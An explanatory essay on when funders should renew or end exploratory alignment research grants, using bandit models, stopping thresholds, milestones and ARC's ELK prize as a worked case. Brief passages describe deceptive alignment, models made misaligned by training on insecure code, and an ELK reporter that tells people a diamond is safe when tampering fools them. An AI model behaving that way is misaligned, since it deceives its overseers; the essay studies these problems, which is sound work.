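# When to renew, scale or end an exploratory grant for alignment research

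## The continuation decision and why it is hard for alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Much of the work outside AI companies depends on grants that last a year or two, and when a grant runs out, the funder has to decide whether to pay for more. This decision is fairly routine if the project has produced measurements, but much less so if the researchers set out to find a new way of thinking about the problem, have produced some definitions and part of an argument, and are asking for another 18 months.

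An *exploratory grant* funds a research direction, or *agenda*, whose chance of working is low or unknown and whose end product nobody can yet specify. Distinguishing the agenda from the people who pursue it is useful because a funder may lose confidence in one and still want to support the other.

Some funders invite such work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research listed 21 research areas, most of them involving experiments on language models. The list also included theory about why models generalise as they do, "conceptual clarity" about the risks of powerful AI, and new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. The funder warned applicants that it would set a high bar for conceptual work and new agendas.

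### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. It mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, puts its AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the investor Jaan Tallinn through panels of "recommenders". A 2025 round worth $34.92 million had twelve of them, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which pools public, corporate and philanthropic money. The project chose 60 projects from more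 than 800 applications in its first round, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also British and public, funds high-risk research, including Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI.

### Empirical and conceptual projects

Alignment projects differ in how soon anyone can tell whether they have worked. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, a single number either improves or does not. "Normal science" may lack such a number, but experiments and mathematical proof still limit what researchers can reasonably believe. In conceptual research, neither is much help when someone has to judge the work, so evaluators can only think and argue about it.

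Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. Carlsmith's examples include a study in which language models trained on insecure code became misaligned, and another on whether supervision by a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Projects like these can yield measurements within months, and now sometimes much faster. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine AI agents worked in parallel on a version of the weak-supervision problem. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means the method does as well as training on correct answers.

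The conceptual examples, by contrast, include attempts to formalise what an agent is, to describe reasoning under logical uncertainty, and to analyse the risks that arise when training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. Such a project may run for years and yield only *conceptual results*, meaning definitions, theorems, arguments or counterexamples that change how people understand a problem, without a measured effect on any AI system. Other mathematicians can check the proof of a theorem about agents, but the theorem is useful for alignment only if its definition of an agent captures something about real AI systems, which the proof does not show.

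"Conceptual" here describes how research can be tested, not how deep or brilliant it is. Carlsmith points out that relativity would not qualify, because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. Research can also stop being conceptual. Discussions of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training for strategic reasons, were largely theoretical until models became capable enough for experiments. This is difficult for a funder because an agenda can go years without producing evidence and then become testable through progress elsewhere, and nobody can reliably predict when.

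### Four choices and two errors

Suppose a funder pays two researchers a total of £200,000 a year to pursue a conceptual agenda, starting with an 18-month grant of £300,000. At the outset, the funder thinks the agenda has a 20% chance of being workable, meaning that with enough further effort it would produce something useful for making AI systems safe. This size and length are not unusual. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for its 2025 grants, and Coefficient Giving expected single projects to take six months to two years.

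As the 18 months run out, the funder reaches a *gate*, the dated decision at which it compares the evidence with its criteria. It may have named *continuation milestones* beforehand, events or findings that bear on whether funding goes on, such as a proof of a certain theorem or a counterexample to it. It may also have set only a *soft deadline*, after which funding becomes uncertain without necessarily ending. At the gate it has four choices:

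- **Renew** at the same size, which here means another £300,000 for another 18 months.
- **Scale** the grant, for example by paying for a team of five.
- **Redirect** it, usually by keeping the researchers and changing the question.
- **End** it, perhaps with an *exit grant* that gives the researchers time to find other funding or wind down.

A funder can make more than one of these choices in the same programme. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop machine-learning capabilities for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a preliminary phase that paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025 the agency cancelled the main award. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI systems had improved faster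 than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed capabilities. ARIA cancelled the award mainly because of this outside progress, which had little to do with how well the teams had done. It also redirected another strand, a set of mathematical tools, from the control of physical systems towards wider uses such as verifying software.

Sometimes the funder's plans determine whether a grant continues. The British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project when it announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

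A funder can end an agenda that would have worked (a *false stop*) or pay for more work on one that will not (a *false continuation*). Suppose it had a hundred grants like the one above and learned nothing from the first 18 months. If it ended them all, it would make 20 false stops. If it renewed them all, it would make 80 false continuations, at a cost of £24 million, to keep the 20 workable agendas going. Renewing them all could still be worthwhile if a workable agenda is valuable enough. The choice depends on the funder's *stopping threshold*, the probability of success below which another period of funding costs more than it is expected to return.

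Wrongly continuing a grant is easier to notice than wrongly ending one, because the funder can compare what it spent with the few results it got. A grant that was wrongly ended leaves little evidence of the mistake. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes how Bessemer Ventures, a venture capital firm, passed up the chance to invest in Google and now lists it in a public "anti-portfolio" of missed deals. Bessemer knows about this mistake only because two other firms invested $12.5 million each. An alignment agenda often has only one funder, so if that funder ends the grant and the researchers move on to other jobs, nobody may ever find out what the agenda would have produced.

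### Why pay in stages

A funder knows little about a research agenda at the start. It could commit enough money to complete the agenda or decline to fund it, but it could also pay in stages to buy some information while keeping the right to stop.

*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) illustrates the value of testing before investing with an invented startup. The startup needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. It is worth $10 million on average, so an investor who funds it outright can expect to lose $1 million. Now suppose the investor can run a test first. One time in ten, the test brings good news and the chance of success rises to 10%. Otherwise the chance falls to zero. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor now spends the $11 million only after good news, when the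 startup is worth $100 million on average. The expected gain is then $89 million in one case out of ten, so it makes sense to pay up to $8.9 million for the test, even though the startup was not worth funding outright.

The argument is strongest where first impressions predict success poorly, as they do in venture capital. At one large and successful firm, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores partners gave startups when they first invested and the returns those startups made. Across American venture capital from 1985 to 2009, about 55% of funded startups closed or sold at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced roughly half of all gross returns. Investors who cannot tell at the start which startups will succeed have good reason to invest a small amount first and reassess before investing more.

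Whether this carries over to exploratory alignment grants depends on what the funder can learn by reviewing the work. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that a test's value depends on its cost and on how much it reveals, which in the extreme case may be nothing. A startup can show a working product or some paying customers. A conceptual agenda might look much the same after 18 months whether or not it is workable, with a few definitions, some promising arguments and an obstacle that the researchers hope to get around. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable the evidence is if the agenda is workable than if it is not. When the ratio is close to one, the evidence gives the funder almost no reason to change its mind, even if the first £300,000 paid for good research.

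### Why the evidence is hard to read

The continuation decision is hard partly because results come late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment with research on AI capabilities, where developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and then judge how far the findings apply. The paper is mainly about AI agents that carry out alignment research, but a footnote includes choosing which research directions to pursue among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

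The support for this comes from the history of physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physics could recover from the mistake because experiments eventually exposed it. This is less reassuring for a funder who must decide in month 18 whether to continue a grant than for a discipline that can wait decades.

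There are also few people who can judge the work, and they often disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement across all judgements was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was 68% for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. On a separate set of clearer cases, the best AI model tested agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

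These numbers may not transfer directly to renewals. An AI model wrote the proposals. A funder deciding on a renewal also has 18 months of actual work to look at, which ought to make the judgement easier. However, all of the proposals were for empirical projects, and there is little reason to expect better agreement about conceptual ones.

Even a capable grantmaker needs time to assess a renewal. In spring 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected the organisation to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year and that it was short of people to investigate them. They told a reader that some grantees were waiting for renewal or expansion and that staff would not be able to look at them soon. If the wait outlasts a small team's salary funding, it has the same effect as a decision to end the grant.

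Finally, the grantee knows more than the funder. The two researchers in the example know how many approaches they have abandoned, whether the remaining obstacle is a detail or the whole problem, and whether they would still choose this agenda if they started again. The funder mostly sees *self-reported progress*, which it cannot check directly. The researchers' income depends on what they report. Even if they are honest, their report may be too favorable, because people who have spent 18 months on an idea are likely to be optimistic about its prospects.

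Stricter milestones are only a partial answer. If renewal depends on the number of papers, researchers have a reason to write more and shorter papers, and the count becomes weaker evidence about the agenda. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as evidence once decisions depend on it. The grantmaker may not be neutral either. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe that investors sometimes have pet projects or want a reputation for being friendly to entrepreneurs, and that both can make it harder to abandon an investment after bad news. A grantmaker who championed an agenda 18 months ago, and who will meet the same researchers at the next conference, is in much the same position.

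## How much a lack of results should change a funder's mind

Suppose the two researchers in the example have had no breakthrough after the first 18 months. This is some evidence against the agenda, but it doesn't show that the agenda has failed, because even a workable one might not have produced a breakthrough by then. The sooner a workable agenda would have produced something, the stronger this evidence is.

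### The update from silence

Economists study this kind of decision as a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, in which someone keeps choosing between options without knowing how well they pay. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models a choice between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that is either good or bad. A good risky option pays out at random times at a known average rate, and a bad one never pays. One of the paper's examples is an oil company drilling at a new site. The company gradually becomes less hopeful while it finds nothing, but a single discovery shows that the site is good. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adapts the model to a situation closer to a research grant, in which one person pays another to work on a project that may not be feasible, and one success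 completes the job.

To apply the model, suppose that a workable agenda yields a breakthrough at a rate of r per year and an unworkable one never does. If r is 1, the average wait for a breakthrough is one year, and if r is 0.25, it is four years. The chance that a workable agenda stays quiet for t years is e^(−rt), while an unworkable agenda is certain to stay quiet. If p is the probability at the start that the agenda is workable, Bayes' rule gives the probability after t quiet years:

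p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

In the earlier example of a hundred grants, 20 of the agendas are workable. If r is 0.25, about 12 of those 20 will still be quiet after two years, along with all 80 of the others, so the probability that a quiet agenda is workable falls modestly, from 20% to 13.2%. If r is 1, only about three of the 20 will still be quiet, and the probability falls to 3.3%, which is low enough to nearly rule the agenda out.

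At the 18-month gate, the probability is 14.7% if r is 0.25 and 5.3% if r is 1.

A funder should measure elapsed time by how much work the researchers have done. Keller and colleagues show that the amount of experimentation needed to lower a belief from one level to another doesn't depend on how fast people do it. If the researchers spent their first six months hiring and finishing other projects, the funder has seen only one year of work without results, and at r = 1 the probability is 8.4% instead of 5.3%. This assumes that the funder knows how much work the researchers did, which it often doesn't.

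### The stopping threshold

To calculate the stopping threshold, let c be the yearly cost of the grant and V the value of a breakthrough, measured as the most the funder would be willing to pay for it. Over a short period, the chance of a breakthrough is p × r × the length of the period, so funding is expected to return p × r × V per year. This is at least as much as it costs while

p ≥ c / (r × V)

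The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. Halac and colleagues derive the same condition with the value of a success set to 1.

This already includes the value of learning, because the only good news in this model is the breakthrough itself, which V counts. A lack of results can only make the funder more pessimistic, so if the next month isn't worth paying for now, no later month will be. Halac and colleagues point out that the discount rate also drops out of the calculation, since the cost and the possible success fall in the same period. Where other results could change its plans, a funder might reasonably pay for a year that looks like poor value.

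The cutoff in the earlier model looks different because a good option there keeps producing gains after the first success, so the risky option is worth trying even when the immediate return doesn't cover the cost. The two rules give the same cutoff if V includes the later gains too. For an alignment agenda, V should therefore include the value of the follow-up work that a breakthrough would make possible, minus the cost of that work.

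V should also include the benefit to people other than the funder. Keller and colleagues find that when several players can see one another's results, each has a reason to leave the experiments to the others, so together they experiment too little. Alignment funders could likewise fund too little research if each counted only its own share of the benefit from published work.

In the example, c is £200,000. If a breakthrough is worth £10 million, the threshold is 2% when r is 1 and 8% when r is 0.25. To find out how long it takes to get there, it is easiest to use odds, the probability that the agenda is workable divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds start at 0.25 and shrink by a factor of e^(−rt), which gives

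stopping time = (1/r) × ln(starting odds / odds at the threshold)

The funder should stop after about 2.5 years if r is 1 and after about 4.2 years if r is 0.25. If r is 0.1, the threshold is 20%, the same as the funder's starting estimate. There is then no reason to begin, because the first day of funding only breaks even and every later day loses money.

Real grants come in blocks, so the funder can't stop at exactly 2.5 years. At the first gate, it has to decide whether another 18 months are worth £300,000. If r is 1, the chance of a breakthrough in that time is 4.1%, which is worth £410,000, so the funder should renew. By the second gate, after three years without results, another block is worth only about £96,000, so the funder should end the grant. If r is 0.25, another block is worth about £459,000 at the first gate, £330,000 at the second and £235,000 at the third, so the funder should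 award three grants instead of two.

### Why slow agendas deserve more time, up to a point

The stopping time doesn't simply grow as r falls. With the other numbers unchanged, it rises, peaks and then drops to nothing:

| Rate r | Average wait if workable | Stopping threshold | Stop after | Workable agendas still quiet when funding stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 0.5% | 1.0 years | 2% |
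| 1 | 1 year | 2% | 2.5 years | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4% | 3.6 years | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 8% | 4.2 years | 35% |
| 0.15 | 6 years 8 months | 13.3% | 3.2 years | 62% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 20% | never start | all |

A year without results is weaker evidence against a slow agenda than a fast one, so the funder's confidence lasts longer. But a slow agenda is also less likely to pay off in any given year, so the funder needs more confidence to justify the cost. Slower agendas therefore deserve more patience until the success rate falls below about 0.26, where the lower chance of a payoff starts to matter more than the weaker evidence. Halac and colleagues find that patience also rises and then falls with the ability of the person doing the work, because someone more able succeeds more often, but their failure is stronger evidence against the project.

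A researcher who says "this kind of work takes time" therefore gives the funder a good reason to put less weight on a year without results, and possibly a good reason not to fund the agenda at all. If a breakthrough is worth £10 million and the starting probability is 20%, no value of r justifies funding more than about 4.2 years without results.

The last column of the table shows how many workable agendas the funder would give up on. At r = 0.25, a funder who stops at the right time still makes a false stop on about 35% of workable agendas, or seven of the 20 in every hundred grants. The funder could avoid these only by paying for many more years of work on the 80 unworkable ones, so a false stop doesn't necessarily mean the funder made a bad decision.

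There is some evidence that people give up sooner than the model recommends. In a laboratory test reported in Hudja and Woods's *Exploration versus exploitation* (2024), subjects chose between a known option and an uncertain one of this kind. They responded in the right direction when the starting probability or the value of the safe option changed, but not strongly enough, and they typically explored less than the model predicted. Grantmakers may not share this bias, because Hudja and Woods's *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (2024) notes that people tend to explore too much when they have several uncertain options, which is arguably closer to managing a portfolio of grants.

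### Guessing the rate

Nobody knows r for a conceptual agenda, but mathematics offers a rough comparison. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the time to resolve them fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or a rate of about 0.006 per year. At that rate, a breakthrough would have to be worth about £170 million for the example grant to be worth starting.

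This figure is probably too pessimistic for most agendas. Bergal warns that unusually hard conjectures may be more likely to become notable, and for a funder, a breakthrough would normally be a much smaller achievement than solving a famous problem. But the figure reflects the efforts of every mathematician who worked on a conjecture, not just two people.

The comparison is also out of date because AI has made some mathematical work much faster. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude had completed the job by September 2026. Open problems are harder. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release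 version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at roughly $10,000 per solution, and the other systems solved none. The test did not measure the ability to find problems. Work on proving a stated theorem may therefore have sped up a great deal, while the search for the right definition may not have.

If r rises during a grant, the funder should add up the evidence year by year. Three years without results at r = 0.1 lower the probability only from 20% to 15.6%. If better tools then raise r to 1, the threshold falls from 20% to 2%, and the agenda is worth funding for about 2.2 more years without results. A funder can therefore be right to fund an agenda it was right to turn down earlier, even if nobody has made progress on it since. If the funder expects the tools to improve soon, it may do better to wait than to pay for the slow years.

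Uncertainty about r also changes how the funder should interpret a lack of results. Suppose it thinks that a workable agenda is equally likely to have a rate of 1 or 0.25. After two years without results, the probability that the agenda is workable is 8.5%, and if it is workable, there is an 82% chance that its rate is 0.25. The funder is now more pessimistic about the agenda and knows that a success would probably take longer than it first thought. It should stop funding the agenda after about three years without results.

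With wider uncertainty, the chance of success falls more gradually. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. If z units of effort have not solved such a problem, the chance that the next unit will solve it is roughly proportional to 1/z. This chance halves when the total effort doubles, whereas with a known rate it eventually shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. This favors long-neglected problems, since a little extra work can double the total.

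How fast a funder should update depends on how confident they were in the success rate to begin with. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Tom Davidson's method for forecasting advanced AI. It starts with an estimated chance of success per attempt and a number of imaginary past successes, which represents how firmly the forecaster holds the estimate. After 100 failures, an estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 if the forecaster began with one imaginary success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson's method also sets a starting date, before which failures count for little because nobody was seriously trying. A funder could likewise give little weight to failures from before an agenda had a clear question.

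### What a milestone adds

A continuation milestone gives the funder evidence beyond whether a breakthrough occurred. Suppose the researchers expect to prove a certain lemma within 18 months, and the funder thinks they have a 60% chance of doing so if the agenda is workable and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a success is 60/30, or 2. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 (a probability of 20%) by 2 gives 0.5, a probability of 33%. The ratio for a failure is 40/70, or about 0.57, which lowers the probability to 12.5%.

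The probability averaged over both outcomes is still 20%. No milestone can make a funder more confident on average, so a funder that expects a milestone to reassure it should already be more confident.

Going t years without results changes the odds in the same way, with a likelihood ratio of e^(−rt). Missing this milestone lowers the odds by the same factor as 2.2 years without results at r = 0.25, or about seven months at r = 1.

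The funder can also combine the two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. After 18 months without a breakthrough at r = 0.25, the probability that the approach is workable is 25.6% if the researchers proved the lemma and 8.9% if they didn't. This calculation is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given that the approach is workable. If the same obstacle held up both the lemma and the breakthrough, the calculation partly counts it twice, and 8.9% is too low.

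The difficulty of a milestone affects which result is informative:

| Chance of meeting it if workable / if not | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 60% / 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 10% / 1% | 71% | 18.5% |

An easy milestone is useful mainly because missing it is a warning sign. Meeting it proves little, so it is a weak reason to renew a grant. Meeting a very hard milestone can greatly change the funder's view of an agenda, but missing it is hardly a reason to end the grant.

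A milestone affects the decision only if its possible results fall on different sides of the threshold. At r = 0.25, the threshold is 8%, and the funder would keep paying after either result in the original example. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 20%, so the funder should continue after a success and stop after a failure. The agenda wasn't worth starting without the milestone, but a success would make further funding worth about £409,000 more than it costs. Since the milestone succeeds 36% of the time, the funder could pay up to about £147,000 for a separate test of this kind. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) finds something similar in a two-stage model. Its numerical examples suggest that splitting a project into stages is more likely to be worthwhile when the initial chance of success is low, and that it can make some otherwise unfundable projects fundable.

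The date of a success matters too. In Wolf's model, good projects tend to complete the first stage sooner, though bad ones can also complete it. Suppose researchers reach a milestone at a rate of 0.6 per year if the agenda is workable and 0.3 if it isn't. Reaching it immediately doubles the odds that the agenda is workable. Reaching it after 2.3 years leaves the odds unchanged, and reaching it any later lowers them. A funder loses this information if it records only that the researchers met the milestone.

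The calculation depends on the 60% and the 30%, which somebody has to estimate before the result is known. The 30% is easy to neglect, because applicants explain what success would look like if their idea is right but rarely say how often a bad idea would get just as far. Goodhart's law can also weaken the ratio, since grantees who aim for the measured result may reach it even when the idea is bad.

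### When news arrives gradually

In some research, the main question is how valuable the result will be, and the evidence comes gradually rather than from one breakthrough. Every few months of work make the likely result look a little better or worse. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives a rule for this case, assuming that the funder pays as the work proceeds, can stop at any time, and benefits only if the researchers finish.

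Let C be the expected cost of finishing, m the expected benefit of the finished work, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain the funder is about it. The rule is to continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ m]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which Y is at least m. It rises with both m and σ, so a project can qualify because it looks valuable or because its value is very uncertain.

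Suppose that finishing a piece of research would take two more years and cost £400,000. If σ is £200,000, the funder should continue as long as m is at least about £314,000. That cutoff is £86,000 less than the remaining cost, so a funder that had to commit all the money now would refuse. Continuing is still worthwhile because the funder can stop if the news is bad. If σ is £500,000, the cutoff is about zero. With still more uncertainty the cutoff is negative, and the funder should continue even if it expects the finished work to be somewhat worse than what people already have, because it would never need to use a bad result.

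To get such a simple rule, Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. When half the remaining budget is spent, σ should have halved. They call this a natural compromise between the views of two economists, Burton Klein, who thought uncertainty usually falls faster than the remaining cost, and Frederic Scherer, who thought it was likely to fall more slowly in many cases.

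Conceptual research could easily violate this assumption. A team may spend most of its budget on definitions and lemmas before anyone can tell whether the theory applies to real AI systems. In the extreme case, the funder learns nothing until it has spent the entire £400,000. With σ at £500,000, the cutoff is then about £321,000 instead of zero, because the option to stop early is worthless if the funder learns nothing early. At the other extreme, a counterexample in the first week might settle the question, which makes the first week worth funding almost regardless of m.

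Between these extremes, Roberts and Weitzman find that the funder should be lenient at the start and strict near the end if uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost. Their example is a new aircraft, for which wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty at little expense. If uncertainty falls more slowly than the remaining cost, the funder should be strict at the start and lenient near the end. When researchers can choose the order of work, they should begin with whatever yields the most information per pound. For a conceptual agenda, this would often mean looking for a counterexample, or checking whether the central definition fits a real system, before building a theory on it.

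In this rule, σ covers only the uncertainty that the project will resolve. Suppose the funder's total uncertainty about the benefit has a standard deviation of £500,000, but most of it is about whether future AI systems will resemble the theory, which the researchers can't find out within the grant. If the part they can resolve has a standard deviation of £200,000, the cutoff is £314,000 rather than zero. The fact that AI's future is important and uncertain is not in itself a reason to keep funding an agenda that won't reduce the uncertainty.

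The rule also requires an estimate of the cost of completion, which is hard to make for an exploratory grant. And it leaves out projects that depend on a sudden breakthrough, which Roberts and Weitzman suggest calling "Eureka" projects. It therefore fits an agenda best once the researchers have a plan and mainly need to carry it out. While they still lack the idea that would make such a plan possible, updating on the lack of results is the better guide.

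### How much the guesses matter

The example gives answers to the nearest month, but they rest on guesses. Changing one of them at a time gives very different stopping times:

| Change to the example | r = 1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | never start |
| Starting probability of 10% | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | never start |
| Starting probability of 40% | 3.5 years | 8.1 years | 9.8 years |
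| Breakthrough worth £1 million | never start | never start | never start |
| Breakthrough worth £100 million | 4.8 years | 13.7 years | 25.1 years |

The starting probability matters most for slow agendas. When r is 1, starting at 40% instead of 10% delays the stopping point by less than two years, but when r is 0.25 it delays it by seven. Two reasonable grantmakers with different starting probabilities may therefore agree on when to stop funding a fast agenda but disagree by years about a slow one.

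Getting r wrong is less costly than the table might suggest. Suppose the true rate is 0.25, but the funder believes it is 1 and stops after 2.5 years instead of 4.2. Without discounting, its expected gain falls from about £524,000 to £456,000. The loss is small because the months it cuts are near the threshold, so each is worth only slightly more than it costs. Getting V wrong is much more serious. If the true rate is 0.25 and a breakthrough is worth £100 million but the funder assumes £10 million, it will stop nine years too early and lose about £4.7 million in expected value.

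V is also the hardest number to estimate, but the funder can start by calculating how valuable a breakthrough would need to be for the next month of funding to break even, which is c / (p × r). At the first gate, after 18 months without results, this break-even value is £3.8 million if r is 1, £5.5 million if r is 0.25 and £11.3 million if r is 0.1. A funder that would pay £50 million for the breakthrough should keep going at any of these values of r, and one that would pay only £2 million should stop.

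## What counts as progress when results are conceptual

By the first gate, a conceptual agenda has usually produced something. The researchers may have proved a theorem, written a definition that other people like, or learned why their first three ideas fail. To interpret such a result, the funder has to consider how easily the researchers could have got it even if the agenda was never going to work.

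Suppose the two researchers in the example are developing a mathematical theory of agents, which they hope will predict when an AI system will resist correction. The agenda is workable if real AI systems behave enough like the agents in the theory.

### Six kinds of evidence

A proof doesn't show that a theory's definitions fit real AI systems, so a theorem is often weak evidence about the agenda. An elegant but irrelevant definition might even make theorems easier to prove. A theorem is better evidence if it could easily have turned out to be false. For example, if critics had argued that no agent could satisfy all of the theory's conditions, a proof that one can would answer their objection.

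When other researchers adopt a formal definition, the funder learns that it is clear enough to use. But they may adopt it because it gives them problems they can solve, even if it doesn't describe any real system. A harder test is to look for absurd things that fit the definition. If a thermostat counts as an agent that resists correction, the definition needs more work.

When a proposal survives attempts to break it, that can be strong evidence that it is sound, depending on who tried. Suppose each serious critic independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proposal, and a sound proposal always survives. A bad proposal then has a 17% chance of surviving five critics, so survival multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by about six. With ten critics, the factor is about 35. But if those ten all try the same three objections, they count as only three critics, and the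 factor is about three.

The researchers might also use their theory to predict something about a small neural network, such as when during training it starts to resist correction. If they write the prediction down before the experiment and the result confirms it, the theory applies to at least one real system. The result is weaker evidence for the theory if people would have expected it anyway, or if the researchers tried a dozen networks and reported only the one that worked. Larger models may behave differently.

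A documented dead end is evidence against an agenda, but usually not much. Suppose the agenda has five possible approaches, and each has a 4% chance of being the one that works. Ruling out one approach lowers the probability that the agenda is workable from 20% to 16.7%, and ruling out four lowers it to 4.8%. These figures assume the researchers really ruled the approaches out. Steinhardt (2018) warns in *Research as a stochastic decision process* that someone whose attempt at an idea fails may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. An explanation of the failure is much more useful, because it may cover the untried versions too. It also saves other people's time even if the agenda never succeeds.

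Finally, people outside the group may use the work. This is better evidence than praise because they are spending their own time on it, but they may be taking up only the question and not the group's answer. Many researchers can work on a problem without any of them having a way to solve it. The evidence is stronger if an outsider needed the theory for some other purpose, such as designing an experiment, and chose it over another tool.

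### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, bases its research method on trying to break its own proposals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans might produce good footage because a thief has tampered with the camera. The AI's predictor would have to account for the tampering to forecast the footage correctly, so in some sense it "knows" about it. The ELK problem is to train an add-on, called the reporter, to tell people what the predictor knows.

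The research proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method would fail. The builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker points out that two reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. One translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe. If training produces the second reporter, that reporter will report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

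The builder might then ask a person to operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool an observer, and label the results correctly. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. This reporter could catch every trick the operator thought of but miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

The breaker only needs to describe a consistent, possible case in which the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. The case doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. A funder can therefore treat a proposal that survives as having passed a severe test, but one that fails might still work in practice.

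In early 2022, ARC invited the public to submit proposals. It listed nine difficult features that a situation might have, based on its existing counterexamples, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that the breaker could defeat only by adding a new one. A proposal that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

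ARC received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. The entries that won smaller prizes had survived the existing counterexamples, and ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions.

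One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In the example, a series of thieves, each faster than the last, put a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so a viewer can't see it happen. A reporter that imitates the viewer would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room had changed. A penalty for sudden switches might therefore favor the honest reporter. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" hardly changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter would be the one that switched suddenly.

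This dead end is useful because the reason for it applies to many versions of the idea. ARC considered several ways to make the predictor's representation smoother and found that none clearly helped.

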